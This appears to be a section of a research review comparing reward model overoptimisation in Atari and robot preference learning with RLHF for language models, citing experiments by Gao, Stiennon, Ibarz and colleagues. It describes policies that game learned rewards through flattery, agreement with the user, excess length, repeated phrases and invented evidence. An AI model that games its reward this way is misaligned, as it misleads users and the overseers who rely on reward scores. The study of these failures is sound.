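Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe how a reward model can learn to reward flattery when the preferred responses in its training data mostly agree with the user. Their method penalises correlation between the learned reward and listed features such as length, tone and flattery. They report that the reward model is more accurate on new kinds of data and that the resulting policies rely less on these shortcuts. But someone has to name the shortcuts in advance, which is harder when the shortcut is a consistent argument built on invented evidence.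 They also do not measure how often people accept wrong answers.

### What changed in the training setup

A pretrained language model already writes sensible text, whereas an Atari agent starts with random behaviour, so training mostly changes which kinds of text the model favours. This should make a flawed reward less damaging at first, because most early responses resemble the labelled ones. However, none of these experiments compares a pretrained policy with a random one on the same reward model, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the more capable starting policy didn't reduce overoptimization. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between learned reward and gold score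 was about as large.

The Atari reward model scored every time step, so an agent could earn reward repeatedly for the same near miss. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model gave each finished summary a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat the task as a contextual bandit, a problem in which each prompt is independent and the policy makes one choice, the whole response. Repeating a phrase then helps the policy only if it raises the whole response's score.

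Preference labels leave a constant in the reward undetermined, but when the reward model scores whole responses, adding a constant to every score gives the policy no reason to write more. A preference for long answers must therefore come from the labels or from how the reward model extrapolates. These conclusions follow from the structure of the two setups, and none of these papers compares scores for whole responses with scores for each token.

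An Atari agent can exploit a situation only after finding a way to reach it in the game. A language model writes its response directly, so the only obstacle to an exploit is that the model may be very unlikely to write it. This should make some exploits easier to find, but nobody has isolated the effect. The difference is also smaller when a language model uses tools over many steps, because it then has to discover the consequences of its actions.

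The small Atari network learned to interpret images from preference labels alone. But a language reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a score, so it can use what it learned in pretraining. For example, when Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

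The difference in reward models has the most direct evidence of the four. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models became smoothly more robust to optimisation as their size increased. Two models with fewer than 3 million weights did barely better than chance, although even these may have been much larger than the Atari network. In the robot experiments, a larger reward model sometimes made the policy worse. But all of Gao and colleagues' reward models started from pretrained language models, so the results show the benefit of size among pretrained models, not how much of the advantage over Atari comes from pretraining.

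### Different exploits, often with a slower decline

Atari and robot agents exploited near misses, repeated movements and deceptive positions, whereas language models more often exploit length, style and agreement with the user. Gao and colleagues mention policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Stiennon and colleagues found a likely cause in their larger reward model, which was biased towards longer summaries. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model scored the improved version higher about 89% of the time, as often as people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher just under two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

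The two groups of exploits overlap. The overoptimised summaries reused the same few phrases for posts about landlords, roommates and girlfriends, which is similar to an Atari agent repeating one high-reward movement.

The decline was also more gradual in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold score fell slowly, than in three Atari games, where scores plummeted. The choice of axis doesn't explain this difference. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* was roughly proportional to training time.

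Averaging may partly explain this. Ibarz and colleagues plotted one run in one game, where a single loophole can ruin the score. A language model's score is an average over many prompts. If the policy finds exploits for different kinds of prompt at different times, the average can fall smoothly even when each kind of response gets worse suddenly. Neither team tested this explanation, and averaging doesn't guarantee a gradual decline. Lai and colleagues' policy collapsed even when its score was averaged over several kinds of test, while the early Pong agents stalled without collapsing.

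### How much the early work predicted

By 2018, researchers had identified reward model exploitation, traced it to distribution shift and recommended collecting new labels during training. The Atari papers had also shown that developers could not trust a rising learned reward without an independent check. Later language-model papers acknowledge the connection to this work. Stiennon and colleagues compare the declining quality of their summaries to similar behaviour in robotics, and Gao and colleagues recommend periodically collecting fresh feedback.

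The early work offered language model developers little help with practical decisions, such as how long to train or how large to make the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues had no way to tell in advance in which games performance would collapse, or how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model before its true performance fell.

Gao and colleagues could make such predictions, at least in their own setup. They chose their formula for best-of-*n* sampling using results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. But the formulas' constants depend on the reward model, its data and the training method, and fitting them requires gold scores. A developer who relies on human judgments would still have to collect enough of them to see where quality peaks.
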